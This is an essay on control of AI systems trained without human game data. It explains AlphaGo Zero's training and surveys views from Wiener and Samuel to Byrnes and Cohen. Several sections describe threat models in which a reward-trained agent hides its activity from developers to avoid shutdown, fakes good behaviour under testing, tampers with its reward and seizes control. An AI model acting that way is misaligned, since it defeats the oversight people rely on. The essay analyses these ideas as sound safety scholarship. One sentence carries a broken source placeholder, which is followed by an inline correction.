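# Loss of human control in systems trained without human game knowledge

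## How a program learns a game without human knowledge, and what controlling it means

Some computer programs learn to play a game from its rules and its score alone, without recorded games to copy, a strategy written by people, or corrections to their moves. They use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number (the reward), and changes so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, a program plays against copies of itself. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, which the London company DeepMind presented in October 2017. It began by placing stones at random on a Go board, and three days later it was far stronger than the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading professionals.

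Writers disagree about whether people control such a program. Some hold that the makers of a machine that teaches itself lose control of it. Others answer that the machine still only computes, and does so toward a goal that people gave it. A third group thinks that leaving out human examples could make a machine easier to control. Much of the dispute depends on the technical question of exactly what people leave out of the training and what they keep.

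### AlphaGo Zero, step by step

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever holds more of the board at the end wins. A program can't try every possible continuation, so it needs a way to judge which moves to consider and which player is ahead. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) uses a single neural network for both, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters and written $\theta$. The network takes in the position $s$ and returns a list $p$ of probabilities for the 362 possible moves (361 points and a pass) and a value estimate $v$, which ranges from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. A value of 0.2 means that the player about to move has an estimated 60% chance of winning. The parameters start out random, so $p$ and $v$ are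 useless at first.

What makes them better is tree search, which means trying out sequences of moves before choosing one. Before every move in training, AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations. Each starts from the current position and follows a line of play, picking at every step the move $a$ with the highest $Q(s,a)+U(s,a)$. $Q$ is the average of the value estimates the search has so far found beyond that move, and $U$ is a bonus for moves the search has neglected:

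$$U(s,a)=c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $P$ is the network's own probability for the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and the constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much the search explores. The search tries moves with a high $P$ early. As a move's visits increase, its bonus shrinks and the choice increasingly depends on its average $Q$. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the search uses the result to update the average of every move that led there.

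When the search ends, the program counts how many simulations tried each move. If the 1,600 simulations split 1,120, 320 and 160 among three moves, the search probabilities $\pi$ are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. These usually favor stronger moves than the network's raw probabilities $p$ do, because the search examines positions that could follow each move. AlphaGo Zero therefore trains its network to match $\pi$, whereas a network trained by imitation would learn to match human experts' moves.

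Then the game ends, and a fixed scoring rule yields the result $z$, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss from the point of view of the player to move. Training changes $\theta$ to make this quantity, the loss, smaller:

$$l=(z-v)^2-\pi^{\top}\log p+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Suppose a position allows three moves. The network gave them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the search gave them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the value estimate was 0.2, and the player went on to win. The value part of the loss is $(1-0.2)^2=0.64$. The move part, with natural logarithms, is $-(0.7\log 0.5+0.2\log 0.3+0.1\log 0.2)\approx 0.887$. Together they come to about 1.53. An update that moved the value estimate to 0.3 and the network's probabilities to 0.55, 0.275 and 0.175 would reduce this sum to about 1.34. The full loss also includes a small penalty on large parameters, which guards against memorizing the training games.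 A real update averages over 2,048 positions and changes the predictions for each only slightly.

If the player had lost, the value part would have been $(-1-0.2)^2=1.44$, and training would have lowered the estimate. The move part would have stayed at 0.887. The result of a game corrects the value estimates, better estimates change later searches, and those searches change the move probabilities. The result is never used to label a single move as good or bad, and nobody writes down why a move is good.

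After every 1,000 training steps, the updated network plays 400 games against the best version so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them. The best version then generates the next batch of 25,000 games, and the cycle repeats. A person could watch this process, but no step in it uses human judgment.

### What the training produced

The first run took about three days and 4.9 million games. Silver and colleagues then matched AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, under the conditions of that match. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, took about 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting version beat AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, by 89 games to 11.

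Much of this strength comes from search, during play as well as in training. The finished program had an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The same network, choosing its most probable move with no look-ahead, had a rating of 3,055, a little below the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015.

To compare self-play with learning from human games, Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same architecture as the self-taught one, to predict human moves in games from an online Go server. They then tested both networks on professional games. The human-trained network gave its highest probability to the professional's actual move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network from the three-day run. The larger self-taught network from the 40-day run reached 51.3%. Yet the self-taught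 player from the three-day run overtook the human-trained one within the first day of training and ended up much stronger. Learning without human games produced a stronger player whose preferred moves matched those of professionals slightly less often, though still about half the time.

This experiment compared self-play with imitation of amateur human games, so it does not show how self-play with human data would compare with self-play without it. AlphaGo Master is the closer comparison because it used the same architecture and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. However, it also used hand-made descriptions of the position and fast simulated playouts, which AlphaGo Zero did not, so the 89–11 score between them cannot be attributed to the human games alone.

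The self-taught program rediscovered much of what people know about Go. During training it found standard corner sequences, which Go players call joseki, and later dropped some of them for variants nobody had played. It also learned in an odd order, picking up ladders, long capturing sequences that beginners meet in their first lessons, late in training.

### The line from checkers to MuZero

AlphaGo Zero was a late step in a long effort to have programs learn more of what people would otherwise write. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a program that looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a formula. People had written the formula's possible terms, a count of pieces and 38 others, and the program used 16 of the 38 at a time. It learned how much weight to give each term, partly by playing a copy of itself, and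 replaced terms that proved useless. After eight to ten hours of play, it could beat Samuel. Eight years later, Samuel (1967), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, conceded that checkers masters could still beat it.

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, was the first self-taught program to approach champion strength. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that started from random weights and learned by playing both sides. In the earliest experiments, its input was only the number of checkers at each location. After 200,000 games it played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had trained on recorded expert games. Human examples were therefore unnecessary for this level of play, but adding Neurogammon's hand-made features to the input made the program much stronger. A later version lost a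 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

The AlphaGo versions that beat Fan Hui and Lee Sedol first learned to predict expert moves and then improved by self-play. AlphaGo Zero used neither expert moves nor handcrafted input features. Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied nearly the same method, called AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a champion program with an evaluation function written and tuned largely by hand, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the other 72. DeepMind used the same algorithm for all three games but trained a separate network for each, and, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained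 for chess cannot play Go well.

AlphaZero used the rules of the game to look ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which looks ahead using a learned model instead. One part of its network turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A second part predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward for any proposed move. A third part estimates move probabilities and a value from each hidden state. The search relies entirely on these predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games.

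| Program | Human-made features | Human games as examples | Rules used in look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program (1959) | Yes, with learned weights | Not in self-play learning | Supplied |
| TD-Gammon (early 1990s) | None at first, then yes | No | Supplied |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | Yes, then self-play | Supplied |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | Yes, then self-play | Supplied |
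| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | No | Supplied |
| AlphaZero (2017) | No | No | Supplied |
| MuZero (2019) | No | No | Learned |

MuZero's look-ahead is harder for people to follow than AlphaZero's, which matters for control but has nothing to do with the absence of human examples. Every node in AlphaZero's search tree is a legal position, which a chess player can set up on a board. A node in MuZero's tree is a hidden state that training only requires to predict rewards, values and moves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such a model "value-equivalent", meaning that it has to give the right answers for planning but need not resemble the thing it models.

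### What people still supplied

Silver and colleagues qualified the phrase "without human knowledge" in their paper by listing the knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did use. It had the complete rules, including which moves are legal in every position and when a game ends, and a scoring rule that gives a definite result even when players stop early. Its input had the shape of the board. Its training used the fact that a Go position means the same thing when someone rotates or reflects it, or swaps the colors, apart from the points that compensate White for moving second. The list includes no advice on how to play. For example, earlier Go programs excluded moves that filled in their own "eyes", the empty points that keep a group of stones alive, because such moves are nearly always blunders, but AlphaGo Zero had to learn this through training.

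The psychologist Gary Marcus thought the list was too short. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) treated what a system can do as a function of four things: built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing a problem, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing except experience. Programmers gave AlphaGo Zero tree search, which it did not learn through play, and convolutional layers, a network design that recognizes the same pattern wherever it appears on the board. Its makers knew Go very well (Fan Hui, the European champion, is one of the paper's authors) and knew what had worked in earlier Go programs. Marcus also compared it with DeepMind's older Atari system, which had no game rules, game-specific input or tree search, and inferred that AlphaGo Zero's extra structure explained part of its greater strength.

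Later results support him on some items but not others. AlphaZero was trained without the rotations and reflections and still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, winning 60 games of Go to 40. MuZero did not use the game's rules inside its search. It still received the board or screen, the list of legal moves at the actual position, and the reward, but it learned the rest. Tree search has been harder to remove. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's search-based training on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man with a standard method that uses no search, learning slowed and leveled off at a much lower score.

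Marcus is right that the slate was not blank, since people supplied the search procedure and the network design. For control, it matters that these are ways of learning and choosing, and do not contain a view about Go that a person could look up, approve or delete. Anders Sandberg of Oxford University made a related point to AFP_PLACEHOLDER.

*(Correction: the last sentence above came out with a broken source marker. The next paragraph replaces it.)*

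Anders Sandberg of Oxford University told AFP (2017) that AlphaGo was not programming itself, and that people came up with the clever ideas that made the new version better.

People also supplied the goal. The reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so a win by half a point counts as much as a large win. Nothing in the learning procedure could have set this reward or could prevent people from choosing a different one.

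### Four places where people may be absent

"No human involvement" can refer to a program's features, its training examples, correction during training, or decisions in use, and these vary independently. Samuel's program used features designed by humans but learned without human examples. AlphaGo Lee used both human features and human examples, while AlphaGo Zero used neither and, according to Silver and colleagues, trained "without human intervention".

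That last phrase describes only what people did, not what they could have done. The engineers could have halted the run at any time, and they retuned the search settings between the two runs. In use, AlphaGo Zero chooses its own moves and when to resign, but so does a hand-built chess program. A Go teacher could also use the same network as an adviser and overrule it. Whether a person approves each decision depends on how people deploy a system, not on whether it learned through self-play.

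### What controlling a program means

Control here means people's ability to set a system's goal, find out in time what it is doing, and stop or change it. Samuel's checkers program is a small example of all three. Its formula counted an advantage in pieces as good. Samuel noted that reversing the sign would make the program play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving pieces away. He wrote that the sign "must be fixed by the experimenter". The program regularly printed its leading terms and their weights, which kept him informed. If learning went wrong, he could restore an earlier state by hand.

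People control AlphaGo Zero's goal as firmly as they did that of Samuel's program. They can stop it just as easily and return to saved versions of the network. Its makers could see ratings, games, move probabilities and value estimates, but no list of named terms, although researchers have since found human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network. Opacity is the lack of an explanation, in terms people can use, of why a system made its choices. It also affects how people can change the program. Samuel could remove a term he disliked, but someone who dislikes one of AlphaGo Zero's habits has no single parameter to remove and must alter the training or add a rule from outside. Reports on a system's behavior must also arrive in time to prevent damage, a concern the mathematician Norbert Wiener raised about fast machines in 1960.

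### When is a control problem distinctive?

A self-taught system can fail for reasons unrelated to being self-taught. A failure is distinctive of learning without human data to the extent that it is absent from hand-written programs (such as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997), is absent from systems trained on human data, and shrinks when designers add human data to a system that otherwise stays the same. This is often a matter of degree, because a failure may occur in every kind of system but more often in one. The effect of adding human data is the hardest to establish, because designers usually change other things too, as they did with AlphaGo Master.

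The give-away checkers example does not show a danger specific to learning without human knowledge. A wrong sign would also ruin a hand-written formula that learns nothing, so the danger applies to any program that maximizes a score. Unfamiliar play is a better candidate. Hand-written programs score positions by concepts their programmers chose, and the network trained on human games matched professional moves more often than the self-taught one did. But the gap was about five percentage points, and a move can surprise an expert without anyone having lost control of the program.

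## The view that self-taught machines escape their makers' control

The fear that a machine could escape its makers' control by learning a game is almost sixty years older than AlphaGo Zero, and it started with checkers programs like Samuel's. Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In December 1959 he told a scientific meeting in Chicago that checkers programs could beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the version of the lecture printed in *Science*, Wiener (1960) concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

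Wiener was arguing against the belief that a machine produces only what somebody put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. The word "completely" matters here because he did not think that a checkers program could resist its programmer.

### Wiener on learning, speed and the off switch

Wiener observed that a program that scores moves with fixed weights soon seems rigid to a regular opponent. Once a program adjusts its own weights, as Samuel's did, tricks that once beat it may stop working. Wiener expected later machines to also improve their own methods of learning. He argued that as this happens, designers and operators lose "an effective understanding of many of the stages" that lead to the machine's conclusions.

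Wiener conceded that people may eventually be able to understand the behavior of any machine they can build. But a fast machine may finish its task long before anyone works out what it was doing, and criticism then comes too late to prevent the damage. He compared this to driving, where a car may hit a wall before the driver can see it and react.

Wiener argued that an off switch isn't enough to keep a machine under control, because if the machine handles its data faster than people can follow, they "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a disease of the nervous system. A patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand, because the brain no longer receives signals about the position of the limbs. Controlling a machine also depends on feedback, in which a person acts, sees the result and corrects the action.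 The off switch is like the muscle in this comparison. Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

The problem in this example was that the owner lacked a timely report on sales. The factory doesn't learn, and six months is not fast, so the point about the off switch applies to any automatic process whose effects occur faster than they are reported. Learning makes the problem worse because an operator who can't predict what a machine will do depends more on reports of what it is doing.

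Wiener's example of war comes closest to the systems that learn without human data. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to launch missiles. Such a machine couldn't learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would change in the meantime. It would have to learn from a war game with rules for victory that someone had written. If those rules left out something the country cared about, the machine might win on points while sacrificing every other interest, "even that of national survival". He therefore advised that when people use a fast machine they can't easily interrupt, they should be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

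In the war game, the machine follows its instructions exactly, and people lose control because they gave it the wrong ones. Wiener also hinted at a stronger claim. He compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slaves of duller Roman masters and wrote that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. He offered no mechanism for this beyond the comparison, and it is the weakest part of the article.

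Even the modest version of Wiener's claim was overstated for Samuel's program, because Samuel could read the weights it printed. Samuel disputed Wiener's account in *Science* later that year. The claim fits AlphaGo Zero much better because its parameters are unnamed, but so are those of a network that learns from human games. Most of the loss of understanding that worried Wiener comes from learning in a large network. Leaving out human examples adds to it only to the extent that it makes the play less familiar.

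### Kissinger on means and ends

Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.*, finished in 1963, defines a learning machine as one that adjusts itself to do better by some criterion of merit. In a game, the criterion is winning. On this definition, the machine needs a criterion before it can learn.

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, thought that newer machines no longer just pursued the objectives people gave them. At a conference, he had heard a speaker describe AlphaGo before it played the world's leading professionals. The idea of a program that trained itself troubled him enough to organize discussions with people who knew the technology, which led to his 2018 essay in The Atlantic, *How the Enlightenment Ends*. Kissinger wrote that automation deals with means, because it mechanizes the steps toward an objective that somebody has prescribed, whereas AI "deals with ends; it establishes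 its own objectives". He added that AI is inherently unstable, since its own operations partly shape what it achieves.

Kissinger's claim that AI establishes its own objectives conflicts with what he wrote later in the same essay. He observed that human players have many purposes in a game of Go, including learning strategies they can use elsewhere in life, whereas AI "knows only one purpose: to win". He also expected AI to win any game "assigned to it". A program that pursues one purpose in a game someone else assigned has not established its own objectives. If it literally had, that would settle the question of control, because people would no longer set the goal. His remark about instability also fits such a program poorly, since the network stays the same while the finished program plays.

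The view is partly right if "ends" means subgoals, the things a player aims for on the way to winning. Deep Blue's builders wrote many of these into its evaluation function. AlphaGo Zero's makers chose the final goal but left the subgoals to training, which encoded them in the value estimates that guide its search.

When a Go program chooses its own subgoals, it does no harm, because only the result matters. Such choices would matter a great deal in diplomacy and war, where Kissinger spent his career. A government that tells its generals to win a war still cares which towns they shell, and much of what people mean by controlling an army is control over such choices. Self-taught systems differ from others in degree, since any program that searches ahead will find sacrifices its programmers never thought of. But a system that imitates people picks up many of its subgoals from them, while one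 that learns from reward alone picks up none.

Kissinger also worried that AI might reach the intended goal but be unable to explain how, which is close to Wiener's point about understanding. He also thought AI would misread instructions because it lacks context. His example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft designed for friendly conversation and that turned racist. Tay picked up its abuse from the people who wrote to it, so it is a weak example of the dangers of learning without people.

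### Byrnes on what imitation supplies

Language models, which learn by predicting human text, make the difference between learning by imitation and learning from reward more important. They are the most capable AI systems most people have used, and they mostly behave decently. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks this gives people the wrong idea of how a reward-trained agent of similar ability would behave.

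Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, responded to David Silver, the first author of the AlphaGo Zero paper, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton had predicted that future agents would learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human data. Byrnes agreed, but he argued that no one knows how to make such agents care about people, and he rejected Silver and Sutton's idea of letting users adjust the reward.

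His argument depends on what a system learns from observing people. During its main training, a language model learns to predict what comes next in a text, and in use it outputs its predictions. So when it trains on what a person wrote, it automatically acquires a tendency to write the same thing in the same situation. Since most people are not ruthless, most of the tendencies it acquires this way are not ruthless either.

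An agent that learns from reward has no such mechanism. Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man called Ahmed in a queue for ice cream. The agent can learn that Ahmed wants ice cream, that queuing gets it for him and that nobody minds. None of these facts gives the agent a reason to queue unless it already wants ice cream. Similarly, it can learn what upsets people or what they consider fair, and use that knowledge only when doing so increases its reward.

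Byrnes thinks human brains also learn from reward, but people are a partial exception. In his account, most people value kindness for its own sake because evolution built social instincts into the brain's reward system. Nobody knows how those instincts work in enough detail to program them. He expects a powerful reward-trained agent without them to cooperate only while it benefits from doing so.

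Byrnes says this hasn't caused trouble yet because developers train an agent, watch what it does, and switch it off and change the reward if they dislike the result. He grants that this "usual agent debugging loop" works well today, but expects it to fail once an agent plans so well that it treats the developers' corrections as an obstacle to prepare for. The agent would then hide what it was doing, and the developers would see no reason to switch it off. As in Wiener's ataxia, the reports needed for control would be missing, but here the machine itself would be suppressing them.

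Byrnes restated the case in more general terms in February 2026, in *Why We Should Expect Ruthless Sociopath ASI* ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). He argues that an AI acting at random would almost never found a successful company or invent a new science, so if an AI does such things, something must explain how it finds the right actions. He sees only two explanations that work in practice: imitation of skilled people, and what he calls consequentialism, which means choosing actions for their results and includes both reinforcement learning and planning. He is happy for ruthless consequentialist programs to play chess or design chips, but he worries when an agent's actions affect people, because a method that selects whatever raises the score has no built-in safeguard against harming them.

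An obvious difficulty is that developers now also train language models on reward, for instance by giving them points for correct answers to mathematics problems. Byrnes told the podcast Doom Debates that month that this training adds only a little consequentialism on top of a great deal of imitation. According to a paper he cited, a thousand attempts at a problem by a model without this training will usually include the answer that the reward-trained model finds at once. By his rough calculation, picking one attempt in a thousand takes $\log_2 1000\approx 10$ bits of information, whereas a network with random weights might produce the right answer once in $10^{100}$ attempts, so picking it out would take about 332 bits.

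In *LLMs Are Still Mostly Powered by Imitative Learning, Not RL*, Byrnes made a similar comparison per hour of computing. He originally wrote in a heading that an hour of reinforcement learning should contribute far less to a model's capabilities than an hour of imitation. A reader suggested that most of the information a model gets from imitation is about things nobody needs, while reinforcement learning directly trains the skills developers want. Byrnes then narrowed the heading to claim only that an hour of reinforcement learning conveys far less information.

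The correction also matters for control, because ten bits is enough to turn something a model does once in a thousand attempts into something it usually does. That is welcome if the rare behavior is a clever proof, but if it's a lie that earns a higher score, a small amount of reward training could undo much of the good behavior the model learned by imitation. So we can infer less from the calculation than it seems about how safe a mixture of imitation and reward would be.

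Byrnes doesn't expect the mixture to last. In the February post, he argued that language models will either keep drawing their abilities mainly from imitation and be overtaken by another kind of AI, or go far beyond human knowledge through some method that has to select ideas by their results. A commenter objected that people invent things by choosing what works and still have human feelings, so a system that began by imitating people might do the same. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend thousands of years in a sealed box, building a science of their own. They need some way to choose which new ideas to keep. If they choose by results, he thinks, the influence of the original human text will fade over the centuries.

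The two sides disagree about whether decency learned from people would persist through a long period of learning from results, and neither has an experiment that settles it. Byrnes holds that the good behavior of current language models is no evidence about such a future system, and he considers today's reinforcement learning agents weak in many ways, so his prediction is hard to test for now. He admitted in the interview that, if forced to guess in advance, he would have expected language models to be less capable than they turned out to be.

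The argument seems right that reward alone gives an agent no reason to treat people well unless doing so raises the reward. AlphaGo Zero shows how little of human preference a pure reward learner needs to excel. The further claim, that an agent with no reason to treat people well will deceive them and take control, depends on the agent having something to gain by doing so.

### A legal category for long-term planners

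Michael Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has tried to state the conditions under which an artificial agent would escape its makers' control. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, he assumed that the agent can form hypotheses about the world at least as well as a person can, and that it gathers information whenever the information is worth the effort. He also assumed that it has not ruled out in advance that interfering with the equipment that delivers its reward could earn it a high reward, and that the downside of trying this is not extremely large. Finally, he assumed that some available course of action would put the agent in charge. Cohen concluded that such an agent would probably take over, set its own reward to the maximum, and keep using resources to guard against interruption, because the chance of an interruption never falls quite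 to zero.

The argument depends heavily on its assumption about interfering with the reward. Cohen acknowledged that many people would refuse to enter a machine that fed them pleasant experiences, and that nobody understands the brain well enough to say why. He thinks a capable reward learner would be more open to such options, because it does better by considering every possible source of reward. AlphaGo Zero falls well short of this condition. Its search covers only legal Go moves, so it cannot represent tampering with the scoring as an option.

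With Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, Cohen turned this concern into a proposal for regulation, which *Science* published in 2024. It singles out "long-term planning agents", algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to better serve a given goal over a long period. Reinforcement learning agents with long horizons are the main example. According to *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by Cohen's institute, CHAI, the five authors want governments to ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and to control the resources needed to build them.

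They want a ban because they think testing would not work. To find out whether an agent would escape human control if it could, testers must give it the chance. The agent may take the chance if it is real, and a capable agent may notice if it is fake and behave well until its release. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that tests using a fake chance might succeed for years, and fill hundreds of papers, with agents that can't tell they are being tested. Those results would not show how the first agent that can tell would behave.

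The proposal would permit systems that only imitate people because, Cohen argues, a better imitation of a person is still only as capable in its actions as that person, even if the computation behind it is far more powerful. This position is close to Byrnes's. But the legal category depends on how an agent chooses its actions, so it would include an agent that started from human examples and then trained for years on long-term reward. The proposal would not restrict a Go program, whose objective is limited to the game and whose abilities threaten nobody.

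The boundary is hard to draw in practice. Cohen suggested using the amount of computation in training as a rough measure of capability, and accepted that any such boundary would include some harmless systems. Osogami's *AI Agents Should Be Regulated Based on Autonomous Action Sequences* (2025) proposes using how autonomously an agent operates instead.

Cohen does think the problem has solutions, and his talk abstract *The Loss of Control of AI* (2026) lists three: imitating people, making agents pessimistic (so that they judge an action by the worst outcome they find plausible), and making them myopic (so that they care only about reward in the near future). Each seems to make the system less capable, so he expects companies and countries to avoid these methods unless they agree to act together. Game programs already have a kind of myopia. In Go, for example, the reward arrives when the game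 ends, and nothing that happens afterwards can change it.

### Oversight of many small decisions

People can lose track of a system even if it isn't clever enough to plot against anyone. *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) examines what would happen if ordinary institutions used agents that combine neural networks with learning from reward. Most AI systems at the time supported an identifiable decision, such as a doctor's diagnosis, and the doctor could exercise oversight by rejecting the advice. But an agent that manages a building's energy use may make hundreds of small adjustments in a short time. No one can approve each of them, and there may be too many to review even afterwards.

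Whittlestone and colleagues considered other forms of human oversight. People could watch the system as it runs, check its decisions later, or set limits in advance so that it shuts down and alerts someone when a reading goes too high or too low. They did not settle whether such limits provide enough oversight or whether people should keep these systems out of some uses until something better exists. They also expected economic pressure to reduce human oversight, because waiting for a person is slow.

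A conventional thermostat controller also makes many small decisions, but this worries no one because its engineers can read the rule that produces them. A learned policy is harder to oversee because it has no short rule to read and acts too fast for people to watch. The problem gets worse if the agent keeps learning after its release, since passing a check in March may be weak evidence of how it will behave in June.

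Human data would directly reduce one problem in their account. An agent that learns by trial and error has to make a mistake to learn to avoid it. A system trained on records of careful drivers can learn to stop for pedestrians without ever hitting one. Without such records, the safe place for an agent to make mistakes is a simulation. As in Wiener's war game, the agent then becomes good at the simulation, whatever its designers left out. Whittlestone and colleagues also noted that if companies can train agents entirely in private simulations, the public will see fewer warning signs before the finished system arrives.

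### Understanding, goals and speed

Writers who hold this view tend to treat three claims as one: that people can't understand what a self-taught machine is doing, that it may pursue the wrong goals, and that it acts too fast for them to step in. Each can be true without the others. A calculator works faster than anyone can follow, but people know its method and its purpose. A Go program that took a week over each move would be as hard to explain as a fast one. Wiener's bottle factory was slow and easy to understand, but it ruined its owner because it was given the wrong goal.

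The claim about understanding depends on whether researchers can recover a strategy from a trained network, and on how quickly they can do so compared with how quickly the system acts. Wiener's concession makes this timing essential, because an explanation that takes two years is of little use if the machine acts today.

Claims about goals need a different kind of test. Kissinger's claim, taken literally, is already false for the programs he wrote about. Testing Byrnes's claim would require comparing agents that differ only in whether they learned from people, in situations where they would benefit from treating others badly. Cohen's claim is harder to test, because an agent that met all his conditions might recognize the test.

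Speed is the concern least related to how a system learned. A hand-written trading program can also do damage before anyone notices. The useful evidence about speed comes from systems in operation: how long a fault went unnoticed, whether the people in charge had the information to recognize it, and whether they could undo what the system had done.

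## The view that learned play is still calculation under human direction

Those who think that people stay in control of self-taught programs usually start from the fact that computers carry out instructions written by people. The English mathematician Ada Lovelace made a similar point in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. If that is true of every computer, AlphaGo Zero's best moves are the result of a long calculation that its makers ordered.

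### Turing's answer to Lovelace

The mathematician Alan Turing quoted and answered Lovelace's remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the remark didn't rule out a machine that learns. In Turing's view, Lovelace had only lacked evidence that the machines of her time could learn. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer. Even if it only followed orders, it could, with enough storage and speed, imitate any other digital machine, including one that learns, if such a machine is possible.

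Turing then considered a version of the objection that matters more for control, that a machine can never take people by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him, mainly because he hadn't calculated carefully enough what to expect of them. He expected a critic to reply that such surprises reflect no credit on the machine. Even if that is so, a surprised operator has still failed to foresee what the machine would do.

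Turing attributed the objection that machines cannot surprise us to the mistaken assumption that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. The rules of chess, for example, determine which positions are won with best play, but someone who has just learned the rules knows almost nothing about which positions those are.

Turing thought that digital computers were predictable in principle, because someone with a complete table of a machine's states could work out everything it would do. The computer at Manchester already had about $10^{50{,}000}$ possible states, too many to write out, but a second computer could do the calculation if it was fast enough. In principle the same holds for AlphaGo Zero, since an exact copy given the same random numbers would choose the same move. People could use the copy to predict a move only if it finished first, and the prediction would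 cover only that position.

### Samuel's refutation of Wiener

Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose checkers program was the kind of machine Wiener had in mind, answered him in *Science* in September 1960. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will", and that nothing comes out of it that has not gone in, except when it malfunctions. He argued that the intentions a machine seems to show are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his reply, and Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes it more fully.

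This argument is better than Lovelace's because the part about subsidiary intentions allows for learning. Samuel let his checkers program find the right weights for its terms. If it learned to rate some arrangement of pieces highly, Samuel could say that this followed from his instructions to win and to adjust its weights in a certain way.

As an answer to Wiener, the argument has four steps:

1. A computer that is working properly does only what its instructions and inputs determine.
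2. People wrote the instructions, including the goal and the rule for learning.
3. So any intention the computer seems to have is a person's intention, or follows from one by rules that a person chose.
4. So the computer cannot escape the control of the people who made it.

AlphaGo Zero satisfies the first two steps. Its training began from random numbers, but these do not amount to a will. The third step also holds, if "follows from" covers 4.9 million games of self-play. But it would also hold for the machines that worried Wiener, such as his bottle factory, whose ruinous output followed from a human intention by human rules. A subsidiary intention can follow correctly from the instructions and still be one that the programmer would have forbidden.

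The fourth step therefore does not follow. "Nothing comes out that has not gone in" may mean that the output follows from what people supplied, which is true. It may also mean that people knew what the output would be when they supplied the input, which is the fallacy Turing had described ten years earlier. Samuel's argument supports the claim that people put in the goal, but not the claim that they can foresee and correct the behavior, which needs separate evidence about what they can predict, what they can observe, and how much time they have to act.

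Samuel's exception for malfunctions is also too narrow. Turing had distinguished errors of functioning, caused by faults, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine works as designed but produces something false. He expected any machine that generalizes from experience to make some errors of conclusion. AlphaGo Zero's value estimates are such generalizations, so the program can rate a lost position as winning even when its hardware and code work correctly.

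Whether a machine has a will matters less than Samuel thought, because people can lose control of a machine that has none, as a driver does when a truck's brakes fail. Samuel wrote that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that human actions are as mechanical as a machine's. Many scientists accept the second view without alarm.

Samuel's argument answers both Wiener's comparison of intelligent machines to clever slaves and Kissinger's claim that AI sets its own objectives. It is also a strong argument about responsibility, because whoever chose the goal and the learning rule can't blame the machine for having them. Dealing with a calculation also has a practical advantage, since engineers can copy a program, stop it in the middle of a game, change one thing and run the same position a thousand times, which no general can do with a subordinate. These are real powers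 of control, but they only help if somebody uses them before the program does harm.

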